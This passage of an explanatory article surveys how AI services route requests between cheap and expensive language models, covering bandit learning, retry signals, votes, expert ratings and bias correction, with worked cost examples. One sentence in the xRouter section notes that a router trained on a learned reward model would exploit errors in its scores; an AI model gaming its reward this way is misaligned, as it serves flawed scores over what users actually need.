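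*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found that a stronger model helped most on problems of intermediate difficulty in two benchmarks. It suggests upgrading a middle band of requests instead of everything above a difficulty cut-off. But in one comparison, GPT-5.4 solved a third of the 33 problems the paper classed as hardest, while the weaker models solved none. If each success is worth 50 cents, that gain would easily pay for the upgrade. A middle band makes most sense when a service can upgrade only a limited number of requests.

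Suppose the running example also includes 100 nearly hopeless requests, perhaps because users left out information that any model would need. The small model succeeds on 5% of them and the large one on 8%. A threshold on predicted satisfaction would upgrade these requests first, and each upgrade would add 1.5 cents of value but cost an extra 4 cents. Without a limit on upgrades, this loses only 2.50 dollars in total. But if the service can afford only 200 upgrades, the hopeless requests also displace 100 hard ones that would have brought a net gain of 11 cents each. The total loss is then 13.50 dollars, more than half of the 22 dollars that upgrading all the hard requests would have gained.

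Training one predictor on the results of several models can also make hard tasks look easy. Suppose developers always send database migrations to the large model, and it handles nearly all of them well. The predictor will learn that developers are usually satisfied with migrations, and the router will send them to the small model, which may not be able to do them.

Cursor's categories partly make up for these weaknesses, because a frontier model can receive a kind of task only if it has outperformed the cheap model on that kind. Selection bias could still distort the comparison, and O'Keefe and Volkov do not say whether Cursor assigned models to turns at random.

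Under the 75% rule, a frontier model that is no better than the cheap one still has one chance in four of passing, so with many categories some upgrades will be mistakes. But in the running example, a needless upgrade loses 3 cents and a missed one loses 11, so requiring the 95% confidence usual in science could easily cost more than it saved.

A fixed budget is harder to justify. The ideal rule in the example spends an average of 1.8 cents per request. An optimiser set to maximise performance at an average of 3 cents would upgrade 500 of the 1,000 requests, including 300 easy ones, and lose 9 dollars on those 300. If the number of hard requests then rose to 600, the same budget would leave 100 of them on the small model and lose 11 dollars. Setting a value for success instead of a budget would let spending rise and fall with the difficulty of the requests.

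A common alternative is to predict each model's chance of success and use the smallest model that clears a threshold. *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction* (2025) describes one router that works this way and another that sends problems to a larger model when their predicted difficulty is high enough. The smallest-model rule can choose badly because it does not compare the models' chances with each other. With a threshold of 45%, it would send the hard requests in the example to the small model, although the large model's success rate on them is 30 percentage points higher.

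A router can save money compared with an expensive model without recognising hard requests, because sending requests to a cheap model at random also saves money. In the example, upgrading a random 200 requests costs the same 18 dollars as upgrading the 200 hard ones, but yields about 875 successes instead of 920. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) identifies four common faults in commercial routers, including ignoring difficulty and choosing from a poor selection of models. The paper's own router avoided these faults by design, but didn't beat random routing by more than the margin of error. Cursor's August figures are more encouraging, because a random mix of models can't satisfy users more than the best model in it. If satisfaction with Auto Intelligence really exceeds satisfaction with Fable, the router must be matching at least some tasks to models that suit them, unless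 users were responding to something else, such as speed.

A router trained on logs also goes out of date when models change. *Agentic Routing* (2026) retrains its router in generations. It releases a new version only if costs fall with no loss of performance, or if performance improves within the same budget, and otherwise returns to the previous version. The router does not learn between generations, whereas O'Keefe and Volkov want theirs to update continuously.

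### Learning while serving

Researchers usually treat continuous learning as a contextual bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler sees only the payout of the machine they play. In routing, the machines are models and the context is the request. Each decision follows the same steps:

1. A request arrives, and the router converts it into a list of numbers that represent its subject, length and other features.
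2. The router estimates the reward each model would earn on a request like this.
3. It picks one model, usually the one with the highest estimate but sometimes another.
4. The user reacts to the answer, and the service turns the reaction and the cost into a reward.
5. The router updates its estimate for the model it used and learns nothing directly about the other.

The standard measure of such a router is its total regret over all requests. If a router never improves, its regret grows in proportion to the number of requests, T. For many algorithms, regret provably grows roughly in proportion to √T. With 100 times as many requests, total regret is then about ten times as large, so the average regret per request falls to about a tenth.

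The router needs to explore. The simplest method is to try models at random on a fixed share of requests, while more efficient methods explore mainly where the router is uncertain. *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (Tsai and Tran, 2026) adds a bonus to each model's estimated reward, with a larger bonus when the router has seen few similar cases. In a simulation with 11 models, this router cost about 33% as much as a reference policy that maximised quality. Its average reward was about 0.60, compared with about 0.52 for always using the cheapest model, so most of the reward was available without any routing.

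Thompson sampling explores by acting on random guesses that fit the evidence. Suppose the small model has succeeded on 5 of 10 hard requests and the large one on 8 of 10. Many pairs of true success rates could have produced these results. For each new hard request, the router draws one plausible pair at random and uses the model that would be better under that pair, after allowing for cost. If the router initially treated all success rates as equally likely, the small model would receive about 18% of hard requests. After 100 results from each model at the same success rates, it would receive fewer than one in 1,000. Exploration therefore declines as evidence accumulates, without a preset schedule.

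The definition of a good reward can also vary between requests. BaRP, the router from *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, takes the relative weights of quality and cost as part of its input, so an operator can make it favour cheaper models without retraining. It averaged 73.6% on five familiar tasks, while the better of two routers trained on every model's results averaged 65.4%. Seeing less data is unlikely to have made BaRP better, and the other router may simply have been weak. That router scored 47% on a task with two options per question, slightly worse than guessing. The test used benchmark scores instead of feedback from users.

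Developers can try a simple router of this kind. LiteLLM's *Adaptive Router*, a beta feature, sorts requests into seven types and estimates how well each model handles each type. By default it gives quality a weight of 0.7 and cost 0.3. For roughly the first ten requests per model it relies on tiers declared by the developer, and after that on users' reactions. It detects these by matching fixed text patterns, so a message such as "perfect, that worked. thanks!" counts as satisfaction, despite the problems with polite thanks. LiteLLM acknowledges that the patterns favour English and that the router ignores delay. The router also stops counting at 200 observations for each model and type of request, so it could be slow to adjust if a model changed later.

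### Learning from retries

Ratings are rare and asking for them annoys people, so Bae, Son and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Route and Schedule LLMs from User Retrials*, use retries instead. The service shows one or two answers. The user either accepts one or rejects everything and tries again, with probabilities

P(accept answer j) = exp(uⱼ) / (1 + Σ exp(uₖ))

P(retry) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(uₖ))

where uⱼ measures how well the model behind answer j suits the request, and the sums run over the answers shown. The algorithm learns to predict u from the request's features.

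If users who see only the small model's answer to a hard request accept it 50% of the time, its u is 0. If they accept the large model's answer 80% of the time when they see only that one, its u is about 1.39. When users see both answers, the formula predicts that they will pick the large model's 67% of the time, pick the small model's 17% of the time and retry 17% of the time. Including retries shows whether either answer was good enough, which an ordinary comparison does not.

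Retries add to the queue of waiting requests, so the algorithm also decides which request to serve next. It usually uses a form of Thompson sampling to choose the request and model with the highest optimistic estimate of the chance of acceptance. When a new request has just arrived, it sometimes ignores its estimates and chooses the next model in rotation. The probability that it does this is proportional to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds so far. If the probability is 10% after 100 rounds, it will be 1% after 10,000.

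Bae and colleagues prove that the regret from choosing models grows roughly with √t, and that the expected difference between the queue and the shortest achievable one shrinks over time, roughly halving whenever t grows 16-fold. The proofs assume that requests come independently from an unchanging mix, and that for every request some model is good enough to keep the queue under control. The bounds describe how these quantities change with t, but are too loose to predict their size. For example, the bound on the queue contains the number of features to the fifth power, which is about 8 trillion for the 384 features that the experiments started from.

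Bae and colleagues tested model choice with simulated users. They subtracted a charge for cost from each model's score on three benchmarks, rescaled the results across the models, and used them as the probability that a simulated user would accept the answer. By their description of the rescaling, if every model answered a prompt correctly, the user would accept the cheapest model's answer 99% of the time and the most expensive one's only 10%. Real users don't usually see what an answer cost the provider, so they would have no reason to react this way, and a real service would have to subtract the cost itself. The simulated retries therefore made the best model much easier to identify than real ones would.

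After 5,000 rounds on RouterBench, the algorithm's queue was 3.8 requests longer than the ideal, compared with 110 to 683 for six routers trained in advance. The gap looks large because a modest difference in how often users accepted an answer adds up over 5,000 rounds. Users accepted an answer in 59.5% of rounds with the new algorithm and 57.3% with the best of the others, a difference of about 110 requests. Part of the advantage came from scheduling, because the algorithm could serve whichever request looked easiest to satisfy, while the others worked in order of arrival. In a chat service, serving easy requests first would leave people with hard requests waiting.

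Bae and colleagues used real retries only in a test on WildChat. They inferred a retry when the same user opened a new conversation with an identical or nearly identical prompt. All the conversations used one version of GPT-4, so the test covered the order in which requests were served but not the choice of model.

A retry also suggests that the request is hard. In the running example, the small model fails on 40 easy requests and 100 hard ones, so a failure raises the chance that a request is hard from 20% to 71%. If the service sees only complaints, the chance after a complaint is 45% at the rates assumed earlier. Both figures are well above the 21% at which the large model becomes worth its price, so the service should send the next attempt to the large model.

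This assumes that the large model does as well on requests the small model has failed as on others of the same difficulty. *RetryRoute* (2026), a system for editing images, uses its logs to count how often the next attempt succeeded after each sequence of failures. Success rates drop sharply after a failure, so a service that relied on first-attempt rates would overestimate how often the second model succeeds.

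### Comparisons, sparse ratings and a budget for checking

*LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) trains a router by having two models answer each request and learning from which answer the user prefers, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The algorithm keeps two sets of estimates, each of which selects one of the models, and favours estimates under which some model would beat the other set's choice. An earlier proof shows that its regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best models, grows roughly with √T over T requests if the features describing requests and models are perfect. With standard text embeddings as features, which represent a text as a list of numbers, the router barely learned. When Chiang and colleagues described each model by the kinds of question it was good at, the router lost less reward and improved faster on two benchmarks.

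The learned reward is supposed to include cost, but people comparing two answers can't see what each one cost to produce. A service would need to learn quality from the comparisons and subtract the price separately.

Other routers have only occasional ratings of single answers to learn from. Woisetschläger, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) note in *Cost-Optimal LLM Routing with Limited User Feedback under User Satisfaction Guarantees* that users may rate fewer than 5% of responses. Their router minimises cost while keeping the share of satisfied users above a target. It keeps a running total of how far satisfaction has fallen short of that target. With a target of 70%, each unsatisfied user adds 0.7 to the total and each satisfied user subtracts 0.3, but the total never falls below zero. The larger the total, the more weight the router gives to predicted satisfaction over cost. When a user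 gives no rating, the router updates the total using the predicted satisfaction instead.

Over 11 benchmarks, this router satisfied 70.7% of requests and used 0.59 megajoules of energy on average. Including the energy for training, CARROT, a router trained in advance, used 0.74 megajoules, and the router from Tsiourvas and colleagues used 1.31. The claim that the new method is up to 2.2 times more energy-efficient is based on these figures. However, always using the second-largest of the four models did better on both measures, satisfying 73.2% of requests with 0.55 megajoules. The router's advantage is that it works without anyone knowing beforehand which model to choose.

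The ratings were also simulated, at a rate of 20%. Woisetschläger and colleagues assume that ratings arrive at a constant rate and that requests are independent, but acknowledge that real ratings may come in bursts and be mostly negative. If dissatisfied users are more likely to respond, a router that treats these ratings as representative will underestimate the quality of all its models and spend too much. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) also enforces a minimum quality, but learns each user's preferences too.

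A service can also pay for judgements instead of waiting for users to react. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) assume that people or a strong model can check only m of T answers. They prove that regret grows roughly in proportion to T/√m, so quadrupling the number of checks roughly halves it. Their method selects the past requests that differ most from those already checked.

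In a simulation with six models and 60,000 requests, 20,000 checks of the chosen model's answers to old requests reduced the regret to 1,568, a quarter less than checking current requests would have. When each check revealed all six models' scores on the same request, 1,000 checks, or 6,000 scores, reduced it much further, to 673. This is a good argument for running the other models on a small sample of old requests, despite the cost of judging their answers.

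### What exploration costs

Suppose the router in the running example follows the ideal rule, except that it tries the other model on a random 5% of requests. Of every 1,000 requests, it sends 10 hard ones to the small model, losing 11 cents each, and 40 easy ones to the large model, losing 3 cents each. It loses $2.30 out of $442 in total, or about half a percent. This is twice the loss from choosing the model by coin toss on the same number of requests.

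Showing both answers on those 50 requests would cost about the same. The extra answers would cost 2.10 dollars, and the second answer would sometimes help users. Each request would also provide data on both models. The main drawback is the time users would spend reading two answers, which the reward formula would count as delay.

Exploring less often over time uses far fewer requests for exploration in the long run. The table compares a fixed exploration probability of 5% with one of 1/√t, where t now counts requests.

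| | Tries in the first 1,000 requests | Tries in the first 100,000 | Loss over 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 5% | 50 | 5,000 | 230 dollars |
| Fading as 1/√t | 62 | 631 | 29 dollars |

The fading schedule saves about 200 dollars out of a total value of 44,200, but it makes the router slow to detect changes. If the provider replaces the small model with a better one after 100,000 requests, the router needs about 100 results from the new model on hard requests to measure its success rate with a standard error of 5 points. It gets them within 10,000 requests if exploration is fixed at 5%, but needs about 220,000 with the fading schedule. A service that uses a fading schedule should restart it whenever a model changes. Since providers update their models every few months or even weeks, a small fixed share of exploration may be simpler and worth the extra cost.

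### Training a model to call a larger one

The routers described so far choose a model but don't answer anything themselves. A language model can also learn to answer what it can and call a larger model for the rest. *Router-R1* (2025) trains a model to alternate between reasoning and calling other models, with rewards for the correct format, a good final result and low cost.

In *xRouter* (2025), Qian, Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer directly or to call one or more models from a pool that included GPT-5. The reward was

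reward = success × (K − λ × cost)

where success is 1 or 0, K is a fixed bonus and λ sets how heavily cost counts.

Unlike V × p − c, this reward is zero for any failure, however much it cost. With K at 50 cents and λ at 1, the reward still sends hard requests in the running example to the large model and easy ones to the small model. But it also sends the nearly hopeless requests to the large model, which V × p − c would not. The small model's expected reward on those requests is 5% of 49 cents, or about 2.5 cents, and the large model's is 8% of 45 cents, or 3.6 cents. The large model's reward is higher even though raising the chance of success by 3 percentage points isn't worth the extra 4 cents. Training on this reward therefore puts little weight on cost when a request is likely to fail.

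Training improved the router. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics and science problems, the untrained Qwen model got 57% right as the router, while a trained version got 83% right for about a third less money. GPT-5 in the same role got 84% but cost nearly nine times as much as the trained version. However, GPT-5-nano, which had no training as a router, got 82% for little more than half the trained version's cost. A service could therefore have got almost the same result by choosing a better small model instead of training one.

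Qian and colleagues report that the router learned only to read the request, pick a model and format the response. They had hoped it would also switch models in response to intermediate results, or refine an answer over several calls. A heavier penalty on cost didn't reliably reduce spending.

xRouter's reward came from checking answers to benchmark problems, mostly in mathematics, code and reasoning, rather than from users. Usage data would be hard to substitute directly, because this kind of training has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the rewards, while a user normally reacts to only one answer. A service would first have to train a reward model on its users' reactions and use it to score the other attempts. The router would then learn to exploit any errors in those scores.

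## Usage data compared with direct human ratings

A service can ask people to rate answers instead of inferring from users' behaviour whether an answer succeeded. It can put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under the answer, ask volunteers to vote between two answers, or pay experts to grade them. These ratings are easier to interpret than a user's retry or silence, but they are much scarcer and also contain errors.

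### What logs and raters can see

| | Usage logs | Thumbs in the product | Volunteer votes | Paid experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Nearly every request | A few per cent of answers | Millions in total | As many as the budget allows |
| Price of one judgement | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | The computing for two answers | 1 dollar to well over 10 |
| Delay | Seconds to weeks | Seconds | Seconds | Weeks |
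| Requests | Real | Real | Often invented to test the models | Real, if sampled from traffic |
| Sees both answers | Rarely | No | Yes | If the service shows both |
| Knows which model answered | Often | Often | No | Not if the service hides it |
| Expertise | Knows their own task | Knows their own task | Unknown | Selected for it |
| Likely manipulation | Complaining to get the large model | Complaining to get the large model | Voting for a model they recognise | Handing the work to an AI model |

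Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about 1 dollar or more, and sometimes above 10, while a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Lambert says a fairly small contract with a data company costs about 500,000 dollars and delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard more of the early ones. Customers have to book specialists in mathematics or coding weeks ahead. At 1 to 10 dollars a label, such a contract buys 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons. The provider may have replaced one of the models being compared before the last batch arrives.

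The best-known source of volunteer votes is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a public site where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It had more than 5 million votes by the time Arena's *Introducing Max* announced a router built on those votes. In June 2025, people were sending ChatGPT that many messages every three minutes.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free to collect, but Woisetschläger and colleagues assume that users may rate fewer than 5% of responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) looked for developers' feelings in the wording of their prompts and found signs of them in about 8% of conversations. Even people who visit a site to compare answers often don't vote. The public platform for comparing routers described in *RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) had recorded 261 matches but only 109 votes by June 2026.

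Users who click thumbs up or thumbs down had a real task and may well know whether the answer helped. But they have seen only one model's answer and often know which model wrote it, so higher expectations of the large model can distort their ratings, as they distort complaints.

Arena hides the models' names and shows both answers, which removes that problem. However, LMArena has described its voters as people who come to explore the best and newest models, so many of their prompts are probably tests, and a voter loses nothing if the better-looking answer is wrong. Some services show pairs to ordinary users too. Lambert reproduces a pair from ChatGPT whose answers were so similar that his choice would have been mostly noise. Users in a hurry may also click at random. If half of all users do, a 70% preference for the large model shows up as 60%, which weakens the evidence but doesn't reverse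 it.

Experts can spot a wrong dosage that a user would accept, but they may not know what the person who wrote the request wanted. That person could rate the answers instead, but people tend to reward answers that agree with them. Lambert lists this as an unsettled question. Raters of every kind also tend to favour long answers, certain formatting and a good opening, so a router trained on their ratings may choose the large model for how its answers are presented.

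Raters also disagree with one another. OpenTrain's *How to scope an RLHF data program*, a guide from a labelling company, cites preference test sets on which human accuracy peaks at 60–70%. It advises clarifying the instructions before adding raters, because the task itself can cause the disagreement. Those figures are for choosing between two answers, but suppose raters judging success were also right 65% of the time. In the running example, the small model's 50% success rate on hard requests would still be measured as 50%, but the large model's 80% would be measured as 59%. The 30-point gap would shrink to 9 points, barely above the 8 at which the large model becomes worth its price. Taking the majority of three independent raters would widen the gap to only 13 points, at three times the cost.

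How much effort people put into manipulating ratings depends on what they can gain. A company gets publicity when its model climbs a public leaderboard, and voters may recognise a model by its style even when its name is hidden. Inside a product, the main gain is access to the large model. Usage logs are harder to fake in bulk because each fake needs a believable account and tasks, but a single automated script can still fill them with thousands of similar requests. Capping the weight of each account limits how much such a script can distort the data.

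### Who is missing

Usage logs, too, leave out some users. When OpenAI samples ChatGPT conversations for research, it uses consumer plans and excludes deleted conversations, closed accounts, and users who have opted out of training, report an age under 18 or aren't logged in. Many providers also promise business customers not to train on their data. Those customers' requests probably include many of the contracts, code and medical notes for which a success is worth most, so a router trained on consumer records may set the value of a success, V, too low.

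People who gave up on the service are missing from its later records, which makes the models look better. Suppose 100 people each send one hard request per week. The small model succeeds 80% of the time for half of them and 20% of the time for the other half, so its average is 50%. If half of the second group leaves, the average among those who remain rises to 60%, although the model hasn't changed. A service can partly correct for this by keeping the records from before people left and following everyone who joined in the same week.

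Usage logs include people who never give a response a thumbs up or down. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback features, contrasts people who actively submit feedback with those whose data developers use without their involvement. Volunteer votes leave out people who don't enjoy testing models. Paid ratings can leave out private conversations, because a service often can't show them to outside contractors.

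Weighting the remaining records can help if some of the people in them resemble the missing people. A service can check this roughly by comparing plans, request lengths and model choices, if its privacy terms allow it. It may be better to let business customers grade both models on their own requests and report only the totals.

### RouteLLM and routing from votes

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *RouteLLM*, that people's votes between models can train a router. They started with 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. After they removed very short prompts and set 5,000 votes aside, 65,000 remained, spread over 64 models. That is an average of about 32 votes for each possible pair, far too few to train a router for any one of them.

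The researchers sorted the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score. They treated the top two tiers as one strong model and the third as one weak model, and kept only the prompt and the winner of each vote. The router learned to predict the probability that the strong model would win on a given prompt. If this probability reaches a threshold, the request goes to the strong model. Raising the threshold saves money because fewer requests go to the strong model.

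Ong and colleagues tried four ways of making the prediction. One gives more weight to votes on similar prompts. Another, matrix factorisation, represents each model and each prompt as a list of numbers and combines the two lists into a score. It then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the difference between two models' scores into a probability. For the other two, they trained language models as classifiers.

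In the tests, the routers chose between GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. The table shows the share of requests that had to go to GPT-4 to recover half of its quality lead over Mixtral. The added labels came from either about 1,500 questions with known answers (for MMLU) or about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost around $700.

| Benchmark | Random routing | Best router, votes only | Best router, votes and added labels |
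|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench (open-ended questions) | 49% | 25% | 13% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 50% | 45% | 35% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50% | 54% | 34% |

Votes alone worked well on MT Bench, the benchmark of the three whose questions most resemble Arena's prompts. On school mathematics, every router trained only on votes did worse than chance. The 1,500 questions with known answers made up only about 2% of the training data but greatly improved the results on MMLU. Part of the gain on MT Bench may reflect the preferences of the AI judge, which both labelled the added data and scored the benchmark. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that AI judges can favour style over substance.

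The largest saving that Ong and colleagues report, a factor of 3.66 on MT Bench, is relative to random routing. Sending everything to GPT-4 would have cost about seven times as much as using the router, at their prices of $24.70 per million tokens for GPT-4 and $0.24 for the cheaper model. But the router scored 8.8 against GPT-4's 9.3, which made up only half the difference between the cheaper model and GPT-4. On the other two benchmarks, the saving over random routing was a factor of 1.4 to 1.5.

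The same routers worked for two newer pairs of models without retraining. With Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet, the matrix factorisation router recovered 80% of Opus's lead over Sonnet by sending 36% of requests to Opus, while random routing had to send 72% to recover as much. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) cautions that routers transfer less well when the new pair's strengths and weaknesses follow a different pattern from the old pair's.

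More fundamentally, votes don't show whether the cheaper answer would have been good enough. Suppose voters in the running example always prefer a successful answer to a failed one, and pick the large model 60% of the time when both succeed or both fail. If the two models' failures are independent, the large model wins 70% of votes on hard requests and 60% on easy ones, so a threshold of 65% would separate them correctly. Now suppose some of the easy requests are for emails, and voters like the large model's style in emails so much that they pick it 90% of the time when both models succeed or both fail. The large model would win 88% of votes on emails, and the router would upgrade them ahead of the hard requests.

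RouteJudge lets voters choose a winner, a tie or "both bad". The last option identifies requests that neither model answered well. A service that collects its own ratings can also ask about each answer separately.

### What followed RouteLLM

Later tests have been less encouraging about routers in general. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets. The best were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the strongest single model, or matched it for 31.7% less money. Several did not match GPT-5, and some methods that choose between only two models, as RouteLLM does, had trouble saving money without losing accuracy. The test included RouteLLM's method, but used correctness checks on answers instead of human votes.

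The figures that Li, Zhang and colleagues published also suggest that a router can do fairly well by recognising only the kind of task. Qwen3-235B, a much cheaper model, scored higher than GPT-5 on three of the ten datasets in the cost comparison, those covering software repair, short factual questions and open-ended instructions. Sending those three to Qwen and everything else to GPT-5 would raise average accuracy by about 1 point and cut the cost by 26%. Li, Zhang and colleagues likewise suspect that much of the gain from current routers comes from broad distinctions such as mathematics versus code.

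*The Routing Plateau* (2026) cites evidence that choosing the model that did best on similar past requests can match the most advanced routers. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports that the best routers score a few points above the best single model and about twenty points below an ideal router that always picks a model that turned out to be right.

Some of those twenty points are probably out of reach, because the ideal router's score includes successes that were due to chance. On hard requests in the running example, at least one of the two models succeeds 90% of the time if their failures are independent. But if nothing in the requests shows which model will fail, no router that decides in advance can do better than the large model's 80%. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* describes the same problem in training data. A label based on one answer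 from each model partly reflects chance, so it is better to estimate the probability of success from several answers.

There are still too few human votes on routers to draw firm conclusions. Lai and colleagues had users of their site compare answers from models that 19 routers had chosen. RouteLLM's matrix factorisation came first, and its method based on similar prompts came sixteenth. With 109 votes in total, even a router that took part in every comparison would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and most took part in far fewer. The site shows users the two models picked by the most routers, so routers that make unusual choices are seldom judged.

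Arena's own router, Max, is backed by far more votes. It scored 1,500 on Arena's leaderboard, then the highest score. A faster version scored 1,495 and began answering more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. A 5-point lead means winning about 50.7% of votes, so voters hardly noticed the difference in quality. But Max was trained to please the same kind of voters who then scored it, and it is meant to pick the most capable model instead of the cheapest adequate one. Arena offered it only for text in February 2026.

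### Correcting plentiful labels with scarce ones

*RouteLLM* mixed trusted and less trusted labels as if they meant the same thing. *Meta-Router* first estimates how the two kinds differ. It assumes that a service has a few requests for which experts, or some other trusted standard, have measured how much better the large model's answer was, and many more for which someone has only said which answer they preferred. For a request q, the bias correction is

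shift(q) = expected gap by the trusted standard − expected gap by preference

The method then works as follows:

1. Rescale the trusted scores so that they vary as much as the preference labels, which are 1 if the large model's answer wins, 0 for a tie and −1 if it loses.
2. Estimate the shift for each kind of request from both datasets together.
3. Add the shift to every preference label.
4. Train one model on the trusted scores and the corrected labels to predict the gap for new requests.
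5. Use the large model when the predicted gap exceeds a threshold that reflects its extra cost.

Suppose the large model's lead on dosage questions is 0.6 when measured by preferences but 0.2 when measured by expert scores. The labels for those questions then shift by −0.4, so each recorded win counts as 0.6 and each tie as −0.4. On questions about sleep habits, the two measures might agree, and the labels would not change.

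Step 2 is the difficult one because most requests have only one kind of judgement. *Meta-Router* treats the missing judgement as a counterfactual outcome, just as other methods treat the answer of the model that wasn't used. One version applies the doubly robust formula to the two judgements. Another, the R-learner, subtracts from each label the value predicted from the request alone, then measures how much of the remainder depends on the kind of judgement.

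The main test used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 healthcare conversations with grading criteria that 262 physicians helped write. The large model was Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small one was Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5-mini produced the trusted scores by grading each answer against the criteria, and the preferences by comparing the two answers without them. The preferences overstated Gemini's advantage by an average of 0.47 on the scale from −1 to 1.

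With 100, 500 or 1,000 trusted scores, the corrected routers chose better than routers trained on the preferences alone, the trusted scores alone or an uncorrected mixture of the two. Their advantage was largest with the fewest trusted scores. Routers trained on the preferences alone or on the mixture did little better than random routing. Skipping the rescaling in step 1 removed most of the advantage over using trusted scores alone. On 676 questions about law and finance, with only 50 to 150 trusted scores, the doubly robust version still had an advantage, but the R-learner had no clear advantage.

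Subtracting the average bias from every preference label worked no better than leaving the bias in. *Meta-Router* concludes that the bias differs between requests. This is probably right, but the test couldn't show the full value of subtracting the average. It compared routers that sent the same share of requests to the large model, so only the ranking of requests mattered. A real service also has to decide how many requests to send to the large model. If the preferences overstate that model's lead across all requests, subtracting the average keeps the service from sending it too many.

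No user supplied any of the labels, so the results are weaker evidence about users' reactions than they might seem. *Meta-Router* acknowledges that direct grading by experts would be better, and points out that an earlier model using the physicians' criteria had matched expert grading. The data were also split at random, which ensured that trusted scores and preferences covered the same kinds of request. If experts grade only medical questions, the method can't measure the bias in preferences about contracts. Usage logs also normally contain a reaction to one answer, not a comparison of two, so a service would have to estimate a separate shift for each model.

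### How many ratings a log is worth

If the true success rate is near 50%, the typical error of an estimate is

√(bias² + 0.25 / number of records)

Suppose an estimate from the log is biased by 3 percentage points because of missing complaints or unrecorded differences between requests. Its typical error is 3.04 points with 10,000 records and 3.00 with a million. An unbiased random sample of about 278 ratings (0.25 / 0.03²) has a standard error of 3 points, so it is as accurate as even an unlimited number of log records. A sample of 1,000 ratings would be nearly twice as accurate. At 10 dollars per rating, 278 ratings cost 2,780 dollars.

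The number of ratings needed to match the log's accuracy depends heavily on the log's bias. If the log is off by 10 points, 25 ratings are enough, but if it is off by 1 point, 2,500 are needed. Ratings can be biased too, and if raters are 2 points too generous on average, extra ratings stop helping much after the first few hundred.

Routing depends on the gap between the models. If scores from the log are 3 points too high for both models, the errors cancel and the gap is correct. If they are 3 points too high for the small model and 3 points too low for the large one, the gap is 6 points too small. In the running example, where the threshold is 8 points, that error would not change the decision on hard requests, which have a gap of 30, but it could easily change the decision on requests with a gap of 10.

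### When logs still win

Logs are much more useful when a service needs many estimates. Suppose it divides its traffic into 500 types of request, with 10,000 log records for each, and can collect 5,000 ratings. Ten ratings per type are too few to be of much use alone, but all 5,000 together measure the log's average bias quite precisely. The table gives the typical error for one model on one type, in percentage points, if the log overstates success by an average of 3 points.

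| Method | Same bias for every type | Bias varies between types (standard deviation 2 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings alone, 10 per type | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Logs alone | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Logs minus the average bias | 0.9 | 2.2 |

To match the uncorrected logs in the first column, the service would need about 270 ratings for each type, or 135,000 in all. At $10 each, these would cost $1.35 million for one model. If the bias varies a lot between types, the service should estimate it separately for broad groups or use a method like the one in *Meta-Router*.

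Logs also show changes quickly. If the bias stays the same from week to week, it cancels out when the weeks are compared, and 10,000 records from each week are enough to detect a 2-point fall in a model's success rate. Detecting the same fall with ratings would take 10,000 ratings every week. Logs can also record outcomes that no rater can know on the day, such as whether a programmer still keeps a piece of code a month later.

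### Combining the two

A service with both usage logs and human ratings can use the logs to cover all its traffic and the ratings to find out how wrong the logs are.

1. **Define success before collecting anything.** In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), scores from an AI judge and from checking the final answer differed by 13 points on MMLU and 10.3 points on a medical test. The judge gave credit for good explanations, while the check looked only at the answer. The paper recommends whichever measure better fits the purpose of the service, and an audit of the labels before training.

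2. **Estimate each model's success from the logs.** This should be done by type of request, with corrections for missing complaints and for the way requests reached each model.

3. **Rate a random sample of requests.** The sample has to include requests to which users didn't react. For each one, the service runs both models and asks raters whether each answer would have been good enough, without naming the models. In the running example, 300 random requests would include only about 60 hard ones, which would leave a standard error of about 8 points on the gap. It is better to sample more heavily where the logs put the gap near the threshold, and then weight each rating by the inverse of its chance of selection.

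4. **Compare the ratings with the logs.** Rating answers that users have already seen lets the service compare the two labels directly. If they agree on 90% of answers, about 110 ratings measure a 3-point bias as precisely as 278 would otherwise. At the complaint rates in the running example, they would agree on only about two-thirds of the small model's answers to hard requests, and this shortcut would save almost nothing.

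5. **Use experts where users can't see errors.** On medical questions, for example, silence is such weak evidence that expert ratings should replace the log's estimate instead of adjusting it slightly. A second expert should grade some of the same answers, so that the service knows how far to trust the first.

6. **Let AI judges do the routine grading.** Lambert describes human labels as noisy but fairly unbiased, and AI labels as the reverse. He cites work in which the best results came from sending difficult cases to people and the rest to a model. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, propose a hybrid of this kind. People should still grade a few randomly chosen cases that the AI judge finds easy, because the service would otherwise never discover its confident mistakes.

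7. **Keep rating a few requests every week.** A new model can change both the success rates and how readily people complain, so an old bias correction may no longer apply. *Meta-Router* also recommends a small continuing stream of expert ratings, with regular retraining.

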